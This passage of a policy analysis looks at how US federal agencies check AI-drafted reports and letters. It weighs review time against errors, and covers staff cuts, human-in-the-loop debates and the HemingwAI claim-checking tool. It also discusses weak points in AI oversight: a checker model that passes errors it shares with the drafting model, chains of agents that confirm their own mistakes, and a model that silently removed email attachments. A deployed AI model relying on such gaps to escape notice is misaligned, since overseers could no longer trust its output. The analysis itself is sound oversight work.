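In Michael's main example of drafting, an official loads all the papers for an annual report to Congress, and the model drafts in five hours what would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, cites GAO figures showing that the number of these reports Congress requires from the department rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020.

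Michael did not say whether the five hours include checking. At three minutes per claim, checking 100 claims would take all five hours and leave no time for loading the papers or writing anything. The ten-page barracks report needed six hours for the check alone.

On the same numbers, the department appears to have enough time to review these reports properly. If each of the 1,400 reports used to take 200 hours and now takes five, the department saves 273,000 hours a year, roughly the work of 150 people. A six-hour check of every report would use 3% of that. Even a 40-hour check, for longer reports with harder material, would use about a fifth. The savings are hypothetical, but if they are close to what Michael described, a lack of hours is not a good reason to skip the check. The engineers and lawyers who do much of the checking would still be scarce.

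Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, told a similar story in April. A team that owed Congress a report had lost staff, and Glassman told it to use GenAI.mil and "do the best you can". About a week later, the team returned with what it called its best report in five years. DefenseScoop could not identify the report from his account. The praise came from the people who had produced the report, and the anecdote includes nothing about how they checked it. A model can easily improve on an overworked team's prose, and the team would notice that at once, but it might take longer to notice a wrong figure.

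Glassman doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for the efficiency gains, and compared measuring them to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with Microsoft Word. That may be fair for productivity as a whole, but errors in a report to Congress are much easier to count. An office could trace every figure in ten finished reports to its source, do the same for ten reports from before December 2025, and compare the number of errors.

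At the Hudson Institute, moderator Dan Patt asked Michael about hallucinations and about how engaged staff remain if they outsource the work to a model. Michael replied that there are risks in everything, that 50,000 people had taken an hour-long training session with Google, and that the department has clear policies and guardrails. He said the rules for a web browser were "not that different", and he did not describe anyone checking a draft.

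Fifty thousand is about one in 30 of the 1.5 million users Michael counted. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) does mention a waiting list for the training, so staff evidently want it. The browser comparison works for misuse, because a policy can forbid certain prompts just as it can forbid certain searches. It doesn't help when an authorised report contains a false sentence, because the user broke no rule by asking for the draft.

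Light review missed an error in the transcript of the talk. Software generated the transcript, which the institute then "edited lightly for accuracy", but the published text has Michael recommending AI for "modeling and stimulation". DefenseScoop has "simulation", and a spelling checker would accept either word.

### Fewer people to check

Glassman said the department had lost "some really, really good people" through its deferred resignation programme, and that the war with Iran had added to everyone's work. He said staff were under pressure to use the platform, and described leaders as "cattle-driving" everything into it. By law, the defence secretary may not cut planned civilian staffing without analysing the effects. Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* reports that GAO found the department had no plan to review the impact of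 its reductions. The department therefore cannot easily tell whether the people who left were the ones who caught mistakes in drafts. Its responsible-AI office, where Oliverio reported vacancies, does not have the job of reading drafts.

At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because government no longer had the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

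Rojas was talking about AI agents on computer networks, not about letters or reports. He wanted the agents to do the work and report back, but only with minimal privileges, a minimal role, a good risk management framework, and continuous monitoring of the networks and tools. He also called for more regulation of AI. His remarks are not evidence that the Agriculture Department has stopped reviewing documents.

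His conditions do not apply well to documents, either. A network can block an agent from a server, and monitoring software can raise an alarm when the agent tries to connect. The software raises no such alarm when a letter gives the wrong date for a grant, because the system is allowed to send letters. The staff shortage does apply to documents, since the same cuts affect the people who check letters.

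Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection, took the opposite side at the same event, arguing for humans in the loop. Phogat said that someone who gives a gun to a child is still responsible for what happens. He was also thinking mainly of security. His comparison establishes who is to blame, which Rojas did not dispute, but it does not address the shortage of staff to review drafts.

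Officials from other agencies described what they do to manage AI more generally:

- The National Institutes of Health is building shared infrastructure for applying policies and controls on data and spending to its AI systems.
- The National Nuclear Security Administration allows only specific models and monitors them continuously.
- The State Department teaches new foreign service officers which tools to use and how not to use them.
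- The Library of Congress runs experiments in a sandbox, a separate test environment, and has created an "AI ops" role to support staff who build tools there. It gets more proposals than it can support.

All of this happens before or around the writing of a document. It may well reduce how many errors reach a reviewer, but it doesn't replace comparing a finished draft with its sources. Gray Barrett of the State Department estimated that its chatbot, StateChat, saves people about two hours a week. If that estimate leaves out time spent checking, as such estimates often do, reviewing 40 claims a week would use up the whole saving.

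### Four ways to save reviewers' time

If an agency cannot check everything, it can try to focus its reviewers' time where it will help most. The usual proposals for doing this still require some human work, and all of them can fail when two models make the same mistake.

| Approach | Time it saves | What a person still has to check | How a shared error gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by risk | Reading routine drafts | Serious documents in full, and the ratings themselves | A second model rates the risk from a summary that left out the serious part |
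| A second model as checker | Finding the source for each claim | Omissions, and whether the sources are current and right | Both models use the same wrong file |
| Scores for doubtful passages | Reading passages with good scores | A sample of those passages | Both models are confident in the same false claim |
| Review of the process | Reading many similar outputs | Test cases, with new ones after every change | A model wrote the expected answers and made the same mistake in them |

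Agencies seldom state that reviewing by risk leaves more errors in low-risk documents. An office might send 90 letters like the one about insulation grants and 10 repayment notices each week. Each letter has three checkable facts and each notice has 12. Checking everything once takes 19.5 hours. If two people independently checked every notice and the office checked only one letter in ten, review would take a little over 13 hours. At the invented error rates used for the barracks report, the errors remaining in notices would fall from about 0.5 a week to 0.1, but those in letters would rise from about 1 to 5.

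Leaving aside the six hours saved, this trade makes sense only if an error in a notice does more than ten times as much harm as an error in a letter. That may well be true when the notice demands $40,000, but an office that has never compared the two harms is guessing. Homeowners who receive a letter with the wrong date will not know that the office decided to check fewer letters.

### HemingwAI

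The Army already uses a second model to check drafts of acquisition documents, and the Navy's grading tool flags sections where its model is uncertain. Adams and Banerjee (2026) describe how their company, the government contractor ASRC Federal, built and tested HemingwAI, a system that combines both ideas and adds links to the evidence.

The system works with any language model and a library of reference documents. It breaks the model's answer into short factual claims. For each claim, it searches the library for relevant passages and judges whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. A small language model separately rates the whole answer for relevance, completeness and subjectivity. The user sees the answer with supported claims in green and contradicted ones in yellow, and can open the source page for each. The confidence score is the number of supported claims divided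 by the total. In one example, the library supported 18 of 22 claims, for a score of 81.8%.

The company first tested HemingwAI on HaluBench, a public set of about 15,000 questions with answers, reference passages and labels showing which answers contain a fabrication. In random runs of 100 items, HemingwAI sorted good answers from bad 11% to 21% more accurately than Llama 3.2, a small model from 2024, did on its own. The comparison was probably uneven because HemingwAI could search the reference passages, while Llama, judging by the description of the baseline, was given only the question and the answer. Some of the gain may come from having the source, which also helps people.

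A run of 100 is also small. At 75% accuracy, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way, although Adams and Banerjee found the gain stable from run to run. More importantly, accuracy combines missed fabrications with false alarms. Catch rates can differ greatly even when accuracy is similar, as they did in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, so a reviewer would want separate figures for misses and false alarms.

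The pilot used Army doctrine publications several hundred pages long. The company's own subject experts put typical questions to the system and judged the results. Early versions named the right publication, but users had to search it themselves, so the team added links to the exact page. These links are probably the pilot's most useful result for designers of similar tools. During a live demonstration, the model expanded PIR as "Productive Intelligence Requirement". HemingwAI marked this as a contradiction and linked to the paragraph with the correct term, "Priority Intelligence Requirements".

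Adams and Banerjee report "strong alignment" between the system and the experts, and conclude that it can reduce analysts' review burden. They do not report how many answers the experts judged, how often they disagreed with the system, or how long a review took with and without it. They thank three people for helping with the tests, one of whom is a programme manager at the company. The tests show that the system works on real doctrine, but not whether it saves time or how many errors it misses.

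One published example, a question about how the March 2025 edition of an Army field manual differs from the October 2022 edition on a point of intelligence planning, scored 100%. The experts confirmed that the verified claims were correct. But an answer to a question about differences can be wrong mainly because it omits one, and a perfect score only means that the library supported every claim in the answer. The completeness rating is meant to help with that, though it comes from another model. The paper's reference list includes the 2025 edition but not the 2022 one, which may be a mistake but makes the example harder for an outsider to repeat.

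HemingwAI uses the same database to help the model write and to check what it wrote, so an error in the database can pass the check. If the barracks file contains a superseded schedule, the model will copy the old date, the checker will find that date in the schedule, and the sentence will turn green. Adams and Banerjee acknowledge that text can be faithful to an inaccurate source. A reviewer therefore still has to check whether the file is current and complete. Breaking sentences into short claims could also cause errors if the checker treats "may request an extension" and "received an extension" as the same fact.

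### What happens when reviewers read only the flags

Suppose the office runs such a checker on the barracks report, and the officer reviews only the claims it flags. The checker flags 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the right ones (these rates are also invented). The officer gets about 14 flags, which take 41 minutes to check, compared with six hours for the whole report. If the officer recognises 80% of the real errors among them, the report has a 58% chance of going out with at least one error, compared with 38% after a full check by a person and 91% with no check.

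That is a good result for 41 minutes. But if a quarter of the errors come from the file itself, so that the checker never flags them, the chance of a surviving error rises to 71%, while the officer's screen looks much the same. The office could use some of the five hours it has saved to check the most important claims, whatever their colour, and to phone the engineers to ask what is missing from the file.

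The overall score is a poor guide to which drafts need this. A report with 21 of 22 claims supported scores 95%, even if the unsupported claim is the cost of the roof. Another report scores 82% because the library has nothing on four harmless background facts. An office that automatically approves every report scoring above 90% would release the first and hold up the second.

Machine checking also uses computing power, which the department is short of. Harper reports that the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told the conference where Mazol spoke that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity". Stanley wants models no larger than each task requires. This is sensible, but a smaller model may make more mistakes, and the cost of checking its output would come out of a different budget.

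### Reviewing the process instead of each document

An office that uses one agent for hundreds of similar letters could test the agent thoroughly and then read only a sample of its output. This suits repetitive work, where an hour of work on the instructions can improve every later letter. It is less suitable for an annual report on a troubled programme, because each year's report has new facts, and earlier tests are weak evidence of how well the agent will handle them. The office also has to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model or someone changes the library.

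Monitoring a process can miss failures that matter to the recipient. Joe Kochan, who runs an industry consortium on wireless technology, told the Hudson Institute audience that a government office had installed a language model to comply with security rules, and that the model was removing attachments from the emails officials sent him. The senders didn't know until he told them. A log of delivered emails would have looked normal. To catch a fault like that, an office has to ask the recipients of a few items what arrived.

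User feedback has a similar weakness. ASRC Federal plans to let HemingwAI's users mark individual claims with a thumbs up or down and to adjust the system accordingly. If busy reviewers approve claims they have not checked, the adjustments will be based partly on those unchecked approvals. The office would need a small set of claims that someone has verified against original records, and should give those more weight than users' ratings.

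### When the steps join up

In *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that people can keep formal authority over a decision while losing real influence over it. With a simple analytic tool, the person still decides. As the system takes over choosing and ranking the information, the person becomes a supervisor who has less time to think and sees only what the system has selected. When the system becomes still more autonomous, human influence shifts to the people who designed and authorised it, and it becomes harder to tell who was responsible for a result.

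The paper adds that people question a tool less as it proves fast and consistent. If the same data system also reports on the results, its reports can appear to confirm its own errors. Continuous checking against the outside world would prevent this, but it takes time, and an organisation that adopted the tool for speed will be tempted to skip it.

The essay is about military operations and reports no experiment. In document work, a single error usually does less harm, and the facts are much easier to check because a reviewer can normally consult a contract or ask an engineer. The essay's argument about many joined steps still applies. Suppose one agent selects the files for the annual barracks report, another drafts it, a third checks the draft against those files, and a fourth summarises it for the deputy who approves it. If the first agent searches only construction contracts, it will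 miss the inspection report about mould. Even if every later step works perfectly, the deputy will approve an accurate summary of an incomplete report. Whoever wrote the first agent's instructions, perhaps a year earlier, will have had the most influence over the text.

Small error rates also add up along such a chain. If each of five steps goes right 98% of the time and no later step corrects an earlier error, about one report in ten will contain a fault.

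The self-confirming loop is a particular danger for annual reports, because an official who loads "all the papers" is likely to include last year's report. A false completion date that reviewers missed in 2026 then becomes a source in 2027. The model repeats the date, the checker finds it in an official document, and the reviewer sees a green sentence with a working link to a report that the department sent to Congress. An office can break the loop by leaving its own earlier reports out of the checker's library, so that the date has to come from the contract or the engineers each time. Someone should also look at the list of selected files before drafting starts. This takes a few minutes, and the missing mould report is harder to notice once drafting has begun.
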